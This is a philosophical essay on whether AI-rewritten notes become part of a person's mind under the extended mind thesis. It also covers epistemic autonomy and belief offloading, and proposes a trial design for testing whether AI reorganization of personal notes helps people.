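The extended mind thesis holds that an outside object, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind. It implies that when an assistant alters a note, it may sometimes change the person's memory, whereas most people would say that it changes a record of what the person thought. Philosophers developed the thesis with paper notebooks and similar tools in mind, and a notebook that a model rewrites is a harder case.

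### Inga, Otto and the museum

The thesis comes from *The extended mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). One of their first examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head, but about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, people would call that part of thinking, so Clark and Chalmers argue that people should say the same of the button. Under their *parity principle*, something outside the head counts as thinking if it does a job that would count as thinking inside the head.

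"The Extended Mind" (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes rearranging Scrabble tiles to find a word as part of thought. Moving notes around to see which belong together looks much the same, so by this reasoning an assistant that sorts someone's notes takes over some of their thinking.

Gertler, another philosopher, separates this claim about processes from a more contentious claim about beliefs, which Clark and Chalmers defend with a story. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes to 53rd Street too.

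Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. A skeptic could say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of almost everything he does.

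They then imagine a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. If the notebook is part of each man's memory, the two have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

Four features make Otto's case convincing to Clark and Chalmers:

1. **Constant use:** he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
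2. **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. **Automatic trust:** he accepts what he reads there without checking it.
4. **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly the notes count as beliefs. If someone often answers "I don't know" without opening their organizer, their notes are less clearly beliefs than Otto's. That probably rules out most private notes, since someone who has kept notes for ten years may seldom reopen any. Newton uses his wiki daily, but his case is also weaker than Otto's because he has checked the wiki against the original sources and doesn't trust it automatically.

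### An assistant rewrites the notebook overnight

Suppose Otto switches to a digital notebook, and an assistant tidies it while he sleeps. One evening he writes:

> Museum on 53rd St. Closed Weds? Café too loud.

In the morning he finds:

> The Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. It is closed on Wednesdays. You dislike noisy places.

| Condition | After the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Constant use | Holds. Otto still consults the notebook before he goes anywhere. |
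| Easy access | Holds, unless the assistant has moved the entry somewhere he wouldn't look. |
| Automatic trust | Holds while he takes the text for his own. It fails if he learns about the edits and starts checking. |
| Past endorsement | Holds for the address. It fails for the other two sentences, because he only wondered about Wednesdays and complained about one café. |

Constant use, easy access and automatic trust all concern how Otto treats the notebook now, so a skillfully forged entry could meet all three conditions. Only past endorsement concerns how an entry got there. If past endorsement isn't required, the assistant gave Otto a belief about Wednesdays while he slept, before he had read the sentence. Requiring it makes the sentence merely something he will read and probably accept, like a sign on the museum door.

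Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require past endorsement. They call its status "arguable" because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They suggest in a footnote that one could drop the condition, or let history play a part as long as features of the present matter most. They also ask, without answering, whether Otto would believe new information if someone had tampered with his notebook.

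There is good reason to doubt the condition, because Inga's memories can also change without her noticing, and we would still say that she believes what she now remembers. By the parity principle, an unnoticed change shouldn't disqualify Otto's entry either. A company's software changed Otto's entry, while Inga's own brain changed her memory, but that difference seems to matter more for deciding who is to blame than for deciding what Otto believes.

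If altered entries do count as part of Otto's mind, the assistant's mistakes become his. A line it invented about Wednesdays would be a false memory as well as bad information. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) uses Otto's case to explain how false beliefs and distorted memories can arise in a system made up of a person and an AI.

Otto could restore the missing endorsement by approving the changes. If he compares the two versions and accepts the line about Wednesdays, it stays in the notebook because he endorsed it, though clicking "accept all" would hardly count as endorsement.

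If the originals are stored separately, as in Karpathy's design, neither they nor the rewritten pages meet all four conditions. Otto endorsed the original entries but may never open them again, and the rewritten pages he uses every day include parts he never endorsed.

### Objections to the thesis

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse affecting a mind with being part of one. A person needs a lamp to read in the dark, but the lamp isn't part of their eyesight. The usual reply is that the argument depends on what the notebook does as well as on its connection to Otto. His notebook entry guides his actions just as a memory would, whereas a lamp does nothing that memory does.

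Adams and Aizawa also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while written words mean something only because people interpret them. Private notes such as "Late run?" fit that description well. The objection is therefore stronger against counting rough notes as part of a mind than against counting Otto's, which have to make sense without much help from his memory.

Robert Rupert prefers to call such thinking *embedded*. On this view, Otto depends heavily on a tool outside his mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that the two sides disagree about whether anything in a person's surroundings can literally be part of their mind. Rupert argues that notebooks and brains store information too differently to count as the same kind of memory. One of his examples is the generation effect, in which people remember material better when they produce it themselves. Notebooks show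 no such effect, since paper keeps a copied sentence just as well as an original one.

But an unusual memory can still be a memory. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman called Lucy whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, and argue that she still believes what she can readily recall. The dispute then depends on how alike two systems must be to count as the same kind of thing, and no fact about Otto seems able to settle that.

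Kim Sterelny sees tools as scaffolding that people build around their thinking, and considers cases as close as Otto's rare extremes. He also points out that other people can tamper with things outside the head, so there is reason to be wary of them in a way that people aren't wary of their own memories. Clark and Chalmers had answered a similar worry by noting that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. Their answer works for a paper notebook in Otto's pocket but is much less convincing when software actually changes the notebook every night.

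Even people who accept extended cognition disagree about notebooks. *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (Carter and Palermos, 2016) counts a tool as part of a person's thinking only when the person and the tool continually affect each other, as when someone works through a long calculation on paper. A shopping list or a stored phone number doesn't qualify, because the information only travels one way.

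By that test, notes that a person keeps reworking are more plausibly part of their mind than a diary they only look things up in. Karpathy's single long note might qualify. If a model did the reworking, the case would be weaker even if every edit were perfect, because the person would no longer be shaping the notes as they thought. Someone who argued with the assistant about each change might keep up the exchange with their notes in another form.

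### Clark on generative AI

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and that recognizing this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. Adhikari reports that Clark also recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", which in practice means learning to judge what to trust.

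That advice is sensible, but it is hard to combine with the automatic trust Otto places in his notebook, which he doesn't fact-check. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that because language models are often wrong and overconfident, people shouldn't accept their output automatically, so a model used well is "consulted, not extended". The paper prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic trust. These tools adapt to their users, and the paper lists their dangers as dependence, loss of the ability the tool extends, and manipulation through the tool.

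Automatic trust also doesn't show that the notebook is trustworthy. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, treat trust and trustworthiness as separate questions. Otto could trust an assistant that imitated his style even if it were not trustworthy.

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things* (2024) argues that the conditions suit fixed objects that a person carries around, like a prosthesis, and proposes "midtended" cognition as a separate category for generative AI. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, would add maintainability to the conditions because AI takes an active part in a person's thinking.

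An active assistant differs from a paper notebook, but that difference alone doesn't stop it from being part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that a secretary, an accountant or a waiter who knows someone's favorite meals could hold some of that person's beliefs, if the person trusts and relies on them enough. An assistant that maintains a wiki is more like the secretary than the notebook, though people do check a secretary's work, especially when the secretary is new.

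Clark has also studied whether a store of text can extend an AI model, a question easily confused with whether a notebook can extend a person. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) gave a GPT model a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications and concluded that the store did not extend the model. That doesn't settle whether a wiki can extend its owner. Both questions apply to Farzapedia, which Farza built for an agent to read.

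Otto could partly avoid the problem of trust by automatically accepting the sentences he wrote in his notebook and treating the model's as suggestions. This would work only if he could always tell them apart, which is another reason to record where each statement came from.

### Whether altering notes can be a personal assault

Clark and Chalmers end their paper by suggesting that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have "the same moral significance as interfering with their person". Chalmers later wrote that if the thesis is right, stealing a smartphone is "more akin to assault" (quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*).

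Carter and Palermos turn the idea into an argument:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental faculties is a personal assault.
2. A well-integrated object outside the body can be such a part.
3. So intentionally damaging that object is plausibly a personal assault.

They don't try to prove the second premise, and conclude only that the idea deserves serious consideration. In their clearest example, the same malware infects two people's laptops. One laptop is new. The other's owner has spent two years rearranging its folders, setting up shortcuts and adjusting it to the way he works. On their account, only the second owner has suffered an assault. If they are right, folders such as "Job?" could have more protection than notes that someone wrote once and never touched again.

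But assault requires intent and a lack of consent. An assistant that mistakenly drops a "maybe" from notes its owner asked it to tidy has not assaulted anyone. A relative who secretly rewrote Otto's notebook to confuse him would come much closer to committing assault.

Their strongest real case is also quite different from a notebook. Neil Harbisson, an artist who sees only in black and white, has a device attached to his skull that turns colors into sound. In 2012 police tried to pull it off because they thought he was filming them. Carter and Palermos imagine that the struggle had scrambled the colors he hears but left his body unharmed, and they argue that calling this property damage would show a prejudice in favor of biology. Many people would probably agree about Harbisson, who has worn the device almost continuously since 2004, but not about a folder of reading notes.

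One can also condemn interference with a person's notebook without believing that the notebook is part of their mind. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that anyone who disrupts a person's aid to reasoning needs a justification, even if the aid is only scaffolding. They are mainly concerned with how institutions treat people who talk to chatbots, but their point easily extends to notebooks. Similarly, stealing a wheelchair is worse than stealing a garden chair because its owner depends on it, whether or not it counts as part of their body.

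In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned a conviction that relied on a warrantless phone search. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might mistake phones for part of human anatomy. Carter and Palermos see the case as a step toward their view, but the court protected the phone's contents without ruling that the phone was part of its owner.

In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera examines whether a better fit with such ethical and legal judgments could be an advantage of extended cognition. If dependence and privacy can explain the same judgments, the advantage is small.

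### What follows for Otto's assistant

If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the assistant should need something like the consent a surgeon needs before it rewrites the notebook. Otto should know what the assistant will change and be able to stop it. Agreeing to general terms when he installs the app would not be enough. A right to mental integrity, which *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers in light of the thesis, could then cover the notebook as well as his brain.

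If the notebook is an outside aid, letting an assistant rewrite it is more like letting someone tidy an office. General permission may be enough, though the owner would still expect to hear about anything the assistant deleted. On either view, Otto may forget that he agreed, and he would naturally record his agreement in the notebook, which the assistant can rewrite.

A backup makes an unwanted change less serious on both views, but it doesn't undo all the harm. Carter and Palermos accept that damaging a laptop may not be assault if the owner can replace it and restore the files, and they worry more about attacks on the backups. They also argue that people's brains adapt to the tools they use, so in some cases repair would have to include the person. Restoring Otto's old entry won't remove the false one from any memory he still has. If the notebook is a tool rather than part of his mind,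 restoring the file repairs it, but whoever changed it may still owe Otto something for a wasted trip.

If the extended mind thesis is true, deleting Otto's original notes would be like destroying his memories. Even if it is false, deleting them would destroy his property and the best evidence of what he once thought. Companies that store such notes would have stronger duties if the thesis is true, as Carter and Palermos suggest for cloud services, but a duty to keep the originals and let him see them is easy to defend either way.

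For most people, therefore, the thesis changes how serious the wrong would be more than it changes what an assistant may do. How much a person depends on their notes makes a bigger practical difference. Someone with a normal memory can wonder whether they ever wrote that the museum was closed on Wednesdays. Otto may not remember that an earlier version exists, so access to the originals would protect him only if someone he trusted looked at them too.

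## What it means for thinking to remain one's own

Otto's case is about where a mind ends. Most people who let an assistant reorganize their notes have a more ordinary worry: whether the conclusions they read there are still their own. Philosophers discuss this as *epistemic autonomy*, a person's control over how they form, keep and revise their beliefs. They disagree widely about what that control requires, as an invented case shows.

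The person with the sleep problem wrote these two notes eleven weeks apart:

- "Late runs wreck my sleep. Giving them up."
- "Late runs never bother me! 8 hrs after Thursday's."

The two notes do contradict each other. One night an assistant notices this, reads the surrounding notes, and sees that the person also drank coffee on the afternoon before each bad night. It replaces both notes with "Afternoon coffee caused your bad nights, not your late runs." Suppose this is true, and the person reads it at breakfast and believes it.

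### Three accounts of epistemic autonomy

The strictest account requires people to reach their beliefs without relying on anyone else. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on epistemic autonomy, Matheson and Lougheed quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of a thinker who "takes no one else's word for anything". The person at breakfast fails this test, but had already failed it by believing the article Ana sent. Sandy Goldberg's version is easier to meet because it only requires people to have the reasons for a belief, see why those reasons matter and be able to explain them. The person could still do that by opening the old notes and finding the coffee for themselves.

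Few philosophers recommend complete self-reliance. Fricker thinks a human being who tried it would be paranoid or badly irrational, and John Hardwig expected it to leave him with crude, untested beliefs. Nobody has time to check everything, and some people don't have time to check ten years of their own notes.

On a second account, people can rely on others and remain autonomous if they govern that reliance well. In Thomas Scanlon's version, an autonomous person can accept someone else's judgment but must have independent reasons to think it is likely to be right, and must weigh it against contrary evidence. A person who has checked 20 of the assistant's earlier verdicts and found 18 sound has such a reason, but one who accepts the new sentence only because it seems sensible does not. A person who doesn't know that the assistant wrote the sentence can't govern their reliance on the assistant.

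Carter and Levy (2026) argue in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* that any autonomy worth having requires dependence on other people, tools and technology. On that view, the assistant's help doesn't in itself make the person less autonomous, though some kinds of help may. The page for the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* project, which Levy leads, suggests that deferring to others about facts is much less of a problem than deferring about values. If the two notes had been "I'd take less money for more free time" and "I want that job," an assistant that settled the contradiction would be deciding what the person cares about.

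The third account looks at a belief's history. Tweedt, in *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of J. Adam Carter's 2022 book of the same name, describes Carter's example of two psychological twins who both believe that Tiro was Cicero's scribe. Ann read it in a book, while scientists brainwashed Beth into believing it. Carter holds that Ann's belief is autonomous and Beth's is not. In his final definition, a belief fails to be autonomous only if both of these are true:

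1. The person acquired it in a way that bypassed or preempted their own cognitive abilities.
2. As a result, they can't easily give it up.

The person at breakfast seems more like Ann, since they read a sentence, found it plausible, and would probably drop the belief if they still slept badly after a few days without coffee. The case is harder if they mistook the sentence for their own earlier conclusion. Carter counts unsuitable surroundings as one way to bypass someone's abilities, so an unmarked edit might meet the first condition. It wouldn't meet the second, so the belief would still count as autonomous.

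Tweedt objects to the second condition because a device could implant beliefs in someone and also make them give up those beliefs when they met good evidence against them, yet Carter denies that such beliefs are autonomous. Tweedt would drop the condition and judge beliefs by their history alone, in which case much would depend on whether the assistant had marked its edit. The condition is also weak when applied to notes, because the person may be willing to change their mind but the assistant has removed the March note that might have prompted them to.

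Carter also argues that people can lose knowledge when they learn that a belief was not autonomous, for example if an FBI official tells someone that a memory was implanted. A log entry showing that the assistant wrote the coffee sentence at 3 a.m. is much weaker evidence of a problem, but it gives the person a reason to look at the sentence again.

How much autonomy someone keeps can also depend on their skill. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* compares a nine-year-old and a professional editor who both use the writing tool Grammarly, and concludes that the child has minimal autonomy while the editor keeps a lot.

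Someone who has resolved contradictions in their notes for years can judge the assistant's answer better than someone who never has. The chapter also warns of "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep believing they are competent while they become dependent.

### When tidy notes end an inquiry too early

*The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) gives a reason to worry about tidy notes even when nobody has tampered with them. People can't investigate everything fully, so they need a rough sign that they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that people treat a feeling of clarity as one such sign, and confusion as a sign to keep going. But a subject can feel clear to people before they understand it, so they may stop before they find the flaws.

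Several things can produce that feeling. For example, people more readily believe a statement in a legible font. Someone who understands a subject also sees connections, sorts new cases easily and can explain them, so when a system makes these things feel easy, people can mistake that ease for understanding. At a university where Nguyen once taught, a database linked students' test scores to learning outcomes for the class, the department and the whole university, and finally to its "Core Values". Entering scores gave Nguyen a sense of grasping how everything fitted together, regardless of what the students had learned.

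An AI-made wiki also comes with categories, links and ready explanations. A note that reads "Late run?" is plainly unfinished, and Nguyen values openly vague language because it reminds people that they have more thinking to do. An explanation like "Your late runs were never the problem" gives no such reminder and, even if it is true, may keep the person from asking whether stress at work mattered too.

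Nguyen writes mostly about people who fake clarity on purpose, but argues that well-meant systems can have the same effect. The danger is greater where mistakes have no obvious consequences. A bad night will probably expose a wrong theory about sleep, but a neat page on why a friendship ended may never be tested.

All this is a hypothesis, and Nguyen calls for more empirical work on it. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about fluent AI answers, but its data are counts of research papers by theme, which don't show that fluent answers stop people from thinking.

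Errors are also hard to find in disorganized notes. The person's two notes contradicted each other for weeks before an assistant found the contradiction. Confusion may prompt someone to investigate, but a person confused by thousands of notes has little idea where to start. Nguyen also cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that ease is a useful guide to truth where true statements outnumber false ones. A mostly accurate wiki would meet that condition, although its readers would have little reason to suspect the few inaccurate pages.

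Other people shaped a person's thinking before AI, too. A teacher decides which questions a student meets first, an editor cuts a paragraph, and a template with a box for "evidence" makes its user look for some. Cardiff University's *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* (2020) warns that equating autonomy with self-reliance makes it seem that people must withdraw from their community to be autonomous.

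*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses the oldest form of this reply, that Plato's Socrates feared writing and the collapse never came. It argues that AI differs from writing in three ways: AI can replace judgment itself, companies often design it to keep people using it, and it can build up a model of its user. The first applies to an assistant that resolves contradictions. The second applies better to a commercial app than to a folder of text files on someone's own computer. The third certainly applies to a wiki about its owner, though the owner can read and correct that model.

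### When a person offloads a belief

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, try to say when help with information becomes something more. They define belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, keep or revise a belief, and they set three conditions:

- **Uptake:** the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced.
- **Formation:** they reason from the belief or act on it.
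- **Integration:** the belief lasts and continues to guide them in other situations.

The person meets the first condition at breakfast and the second when they start running in the evening again. They meet the third if they still refuse afternoon coffee in the autumn without thinking of the page.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens. Its definition also changes, from requiring all three conditions to allowing that the first two may be enough. And the conditions fit ordinary teaching. A student who learns from a lecturer that smoking causes cancer, quits, and never starts again would meet all three if the lecturer were an AI. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI frames claims in ways the person would not have reached alone, but good lecturers do that too. Meeting the conditions therefore shows that someone depended on the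 AI, but a further argument is needed to show that this was bad for them.

The paper's distinctions are more useful for notes. If the person asks the assistant to collect the conflicting notes and then makes up their own mind, they have delegated only the search. If they accept a settled answer without questioning it, the offloading is "automated". If they also never asked for an answer, as with the overnight edit, it is unintentional too.

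A belief can also rest on an earlier belief that was offloaded. Suppose the person decides they could take the job with the 6:30 start if they gave up afternoon coffee. They did that reasoning themselves, but from a premise the assistant supplied.

### Preserving a person's framing or correcting it

An assistant that finds a contradiction in someone's notes could leave the person's view alone or try to correct it. One argument for leaving it alone is the case against *epistemic paternalism*, which means controlling the evidence someone sees to help them reach the truth. An assistant would be doing this if it hid the first sleep note because the note was wrong.

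Alvin Goldman defends the practice with the example of courts, which keep some evidence from jurors because it would probably mislead them. He argues that nobody can assess all the evidence on everything, so people will often need such help. Matheson and Lougheed point out that this defense treats truth as the main goal. A person can get the truth from a reliable source without understanding how it fits with anything else. Liz Jackson adds that rules of evidence serve a moral purpose, since convicting an innocent person is wrong. She doubts that epistemic paternalism is ever justified all things considered.

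Courts are a poor model for private notes. Jurors must decide someone else's fate by the end of a trial, but the person is deciding about their own coffee and has no deadline. The person also wrote the evidence that the assistant would hide. Asking them before hiding it would remove much of the objection. Robert Mark Simpson argues that people who control information for an inquiry should consult those conducting it.

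But refusing all correction has drawbacks too. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes a dilemma in which people who turn down tools that would help them choose better may lose faith in their own agency, while those who accept them risk what the paper calls "autocomplete for life".

An assistant that only mirrored its user could also entrench their mistakes. If it treated "late runs wreck my sleep" as settled, it might file every bad night after a run as confirmation and every good one as an exception. Guingrich and colleagues warn that a model with memory tends to give answers consistent with earlier conversations, while people tend to look for evidence that they are right.

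*Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026) proposes that the assistant in a wiki like Karpathy's should match the user's vocabulary, the structure they rely on and the context they are working in, but counter entrenched errors and the neglect of contrary evidence. Miteski compares such an assistant to a cane, which follows its user's walk without copying the limp.

In this design, new notes first go into a holding area. On a schedule, perhaps nightly or weekly, the system compares them with one another and with the wiki. A single note that contradicts an important page would not change that page, but three notes that support one another might. Miteski also wants regular audits of the pages that most others depend on. The system temporarily sets such a page aside and reruns questions that used it. If the answers are no worse, the page loses some of its protection, and if they improve, the system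 archives it.

This would give the May note a fair chance against the March one without letting a single good night overturn everything. But Miteski presents no implementation results and acknowledges that the design could still reinforce a user's bad beliefs. An audit also needs someone to judge whether the answers got better, and for a page on why the person left a job, the obvious judge is the person whose view is in question.

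The line between a person's vocabulary and their errors isn't always clear. If someone calls their problem "running insomnia", an assistant that keeps the phrase also preserves the possibly mistaken theory that running causes the insomnia.

An assistant can avoid some of this dispute by pointing out a contradiction without resolving it. It could show the two sleep notes together, with the coffee remarks from the same weeks underneath, and ask what the person makes of them. The person keeps their own wording but has to consider the evidence against it. Xu and colleagues similarly propose that AI systems show people competing arguments instead of a single conclusion.

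### Four conditions an observer could check

Nobody has to settle the philosophical dispute to see whether a person still has some control over what their notes say. Four conditions are observable:

- **They can explain the change.** If a friend asks why the page now blames coffee, they can point to the notes that support it.
- **They can reject it.** The old wording returns, and the assistant doesn't make the same edit again the next night.
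- **They can recover the original.** They can find both sleep notes, with their dates and original wording.
- **They can reach a different conclusion.** They can use the same notes to argue that stress was to blame, and record that view in the wiki.

The first condition fits Tanesini's view that intellectual autonomy is answerability, the ability to form, revise and sustain beliefs responsibly in light of one's own reasons. On this view, "the wiki says so" would not be enough of a reason for a belief. Scanlon's more lenient account would accept "I've checked the AI's work before, and it is usually right about this sort of thing."

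The other three depend partly on the software, but a "restore" button doesn't show that the person could use it well. Margondai and colleagues argue that people need time and practice to take back control once a skill has faded. Someone who hasn't compared two of their own notes in five years may be free to disagree with the assistant but not know how to begin.

A person can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. They could explain the coffee theory perfectly, reject it, restore the old notes and go back to blaming the runs, and the mistake would still be their own.

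## How to test whether reorganization helped

Whether an assistant helped someone depends on what would have happened without it. The person might have left the notes as they were, organized them by hand, or spent the time on something else. Researchers have to choose one of these as the comparison for a trial, and their choice can reverse the result.

### Helped compared with what?

Suppose people close their notes and explain what they think about a subject, a month after something happened to their notes on it. Graders mark the explanations out of 100. These scores are invented:

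| What happened to the notes | Time the person spent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50 |
| An assistant reorganized them and the person read the result | 10 minutes | 56 |
| The person reread them unchanged | 10 minutes | 58 |
| The person reorganized them | 60 minutes | 64 |

The assistant raised scores by six points compared with untouched notes, but scores were eight points lower than after organizing by hand and two points lower than after ten minutes of rereading. An advertiser could report just the first comparison without saying anything false. The assistant also saved 50 minutes compared with organizing by hand, and only the person can decide whether that was worth eight points.

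Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a way to distinguish such comparisons when people use AI to check claims they read online. The *epistemic transfer effect* is the average score that people who practiced with the tool later get without it, minus the average later score of people who did some other activity. In the table it is +6, −2 or −8, depending on the other activity. A negative value doesn't show that anyone got worse, since both groups may have learned something.

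Trattner's other measure, the *tool-removal cost*, compares scores with and without the tool right after practice. If people score 80 with the reorganized notes open and 56 with them closed, the cost is 24 points. This shows how useful the notes are at that moment, but not that the person has lost a skill, because taking away a paper notebook could produce the same gap.

### A trial on people's own notes

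A single trial could compare AI reorganization with both untouched notes and organizing by hand:

1. Researchers recruit 245 people who have kept notes for at least two years, and save a copy of every note and folder.
2. Each person, helped by software, divides their notes into four sets. The sets match in size, age, type of note and importance to the person, and all the notes on one subject stay together.
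3. A computer randomly assigns each set to one of four treatments, and the person works through one set a week.
4. Four weeks after each treatment, the person takes tests on that set. A year later they take tests on subjects the earlier tests left out.

The four treatments are:

- **No change:** the notes stay as they are.
- **Self-organizing:** the person has an hour to reorganize the set without AI.
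- **Suggestions:** the assistant proposes changes, and the person has an hour to accept or reject them.
- **Automatic:** the assistant reorganizes the set overnight without asking.

A fifth set, which the person only rereads, would add the comparison with time spent another way.

Dentists use a similar design when they treat one side of a patient's mouth and leave the other as a control. Smaïl-Faugeron, Fron-Chabouis and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of intervention effects in split-mouth and parallel-arm randomized controlled trials*, explain that using each patient as their own control removes most of the variation between patients. In the 34 meta-analyses they examined, split-mouth trials and ordinary ones gave similar results on average, though the data were too uncertain to rule out a sizable difference. Removing variation between people should help a lot when testing notes, because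 people differ greatly in how they write and how much they remember.

When each subject is kept in one set, the assistant can't link the sleep notes to the bread notes if they fall into different sets. To test an assistant on whole collections, researchers would have to randomize people instead and recruit many more of them.

They should also analyze each set according to the treatment the computer assigned it, even if the person ignored every suggestion. This avoids the self-selection that weakened the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues.

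### When one treatment affects the next

In week one, an assistant sorts someone's sleep notes under "evidence" and "open questions". In week two, the person organizes their work notes by hand and reuses those headings because they liked them. The work notes now partly reflect the assistant's organization. This effect, called *carry-over*, could last longer than any practical gap between treatments.

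In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues had 31 students use ChatGPT for creative tasks on five days while 30 others worked alone. When they later worked without ChatGPT, its users were no more creative than the others. But 30 days after the experiment, their ideas were still slightly more alike (average similarity of 0.39 against 0.33). That follow-up used a single task, inventing uses for a sponge, so it is weak evidence of a lasting effect, but it is a reason not to assume that a month's break is enough to remove the effect.

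Unrelated subjects in each set would limit carry-over, as would hiding the assistant's changes while the person organizes by hand. Researchers can also vary the order, by randomly placing people in four groups:

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | Self-organizing | Automatic | Suggestions |
| 2 | Self-organizing | Suggestions | No change | Automatic |
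| 3 | Suggestions | Automatic | Self-organizing | No change |
| 4 | Automatic | No change | Suggestions | Self-organizing |

Each treatment appears once in every week and comes directly after each of the others exactly once. That spreads carry-over around without removing it.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out how much bias remains in the simplest case, with two treatments in two orders. Call the true effect τ. Call the carry-over gap δ, which is the average carry-over in one order minus the average in the other. Then:

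- first-period comparison = τ
- second-period comparison = τ + δ
- both periods pooled = τ + δ/2

Suppose automatic reorganization lowers scores by eight points compared with organizing by hand, so τ = −8. Suppose also that people who had the assistant first then organize their own notes less carefully, and score four points lower than they would have. The difference is −8 in the first period but only −4 in the second, so the pooled result is −6. This understates the harm because earlier use of the assistant lowered the second-period scores for organizing by hand.

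Researchers often test for carry-over and pool the periods if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test is usually too weak to rely on. It failed to detect an artificial carry-over effect that they added to real survey data. They recommend arguing beforehand that the gap should be small, then reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the result. Here, the gap would have to be 12 points in the other direction to turn a true effect of zero into a pooled −6. The week-one results are free of carry-over, so they can be used as a check, though with only a quarter of the people in each treatment.

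### Six outcomes

No single score covers everything that people mean by "helped". *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for assistants that accompany people over time, likewise argues against reducing a user's agency to one number. The trial would report six outcomes separately:

| Outcome | What it detects | What it misses | How an assistant could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by the author | Changed, added and missing claims | Errors the author can't recognize, and meaning held in folders | Change almost nothing |
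| Retrieval | Faster or more reliable finding | Whether the person understands what they find | Copy every likely search term onto one page |
| Unaided explanation | What the person knows with the notes closed | The value of notes they can look up | Drill the person on likely questions |
| Later decision or essay | Better use of evidence | Whether a sound decision turns out well | Supply polished arguments |
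| Diversity across participants | People's ideas growing more alike | Whether the lost ideas were any good | Add odd remarks at random |
| Naming and reversing changes | Whether people know what changed and can undo it | Whether they would check without being asked | Make a few changes that are obvious and trivial |

In the audit, the person picks 30 claims in each set before any treatment and records what they meant and how sure they were. Later they see the original and current wording of each claim side by side, unlabeled and in random order, as in the comparisons by Belem and colleagues. They say whether the two wordings mean the same thing, which sounds more certain, and which one they meant. Additions and omissions have no counterpart to compare, so the person reviews them in separate lists. Researchers can use these lists to calculate faithfulness and coverage as described earlier.

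The author will often recognize their own wording, so the blinding will be imperfect. Researchers can ask the author to guess which version is theirs, then check whether the author's verdicts depend on the guess. Researchers can also plant distortions in the audit copy to see how many the author catches, and show some pairs twice to see how consistent the author is. Readers in Belem and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about certainty, and one person's repeated judgments may not be much more consistent.

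In a retrieval test, a person searches their notes for the answers to a set of questions. Someone has to write the questions from the original notes before the assistant reorganizes them, or the questions may suit the new headings. A fair question would be "What did I skip on the night I ran late and slept fine?" If each question has a three-minute limit, researchers should report the success rate as well as the time, because otherwise a person who gives up after ten seconds would count as quick.

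**Unaided explanation.** The person closes their notes, explains what they think about a subject and why, and says what would change their mind. They also answer a question they haven't seen before. Then they open the notes and revise their answers, as students did in the study by Chen and colleagues.

Two experiments suggest why the new question matters. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which had 1,222 participants, people lost access to AI after 10 to 15 minutes of arithmetic or reading tasks. They then performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and less educated participants kept some of their gains. But its follow-up covered the task they had just finished, so the earlier help could still be useful. Both experiments measured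 short-term effects, so neither can replace a test after four weeks.

**A later decision or essay** can test whether the reorganization helped. For example, the person might decide whether to take a job that starts at 6:30, consulting the notes but not an AI assistant, and write down their reasons. Graders who don't know whether AI reorganized the notes then judge whether the notes support those reasons and whether the person dealt with the notes that point the other way. The graders should see a plain list of reasons, because good prose could easily raise the score of weak reasoning.

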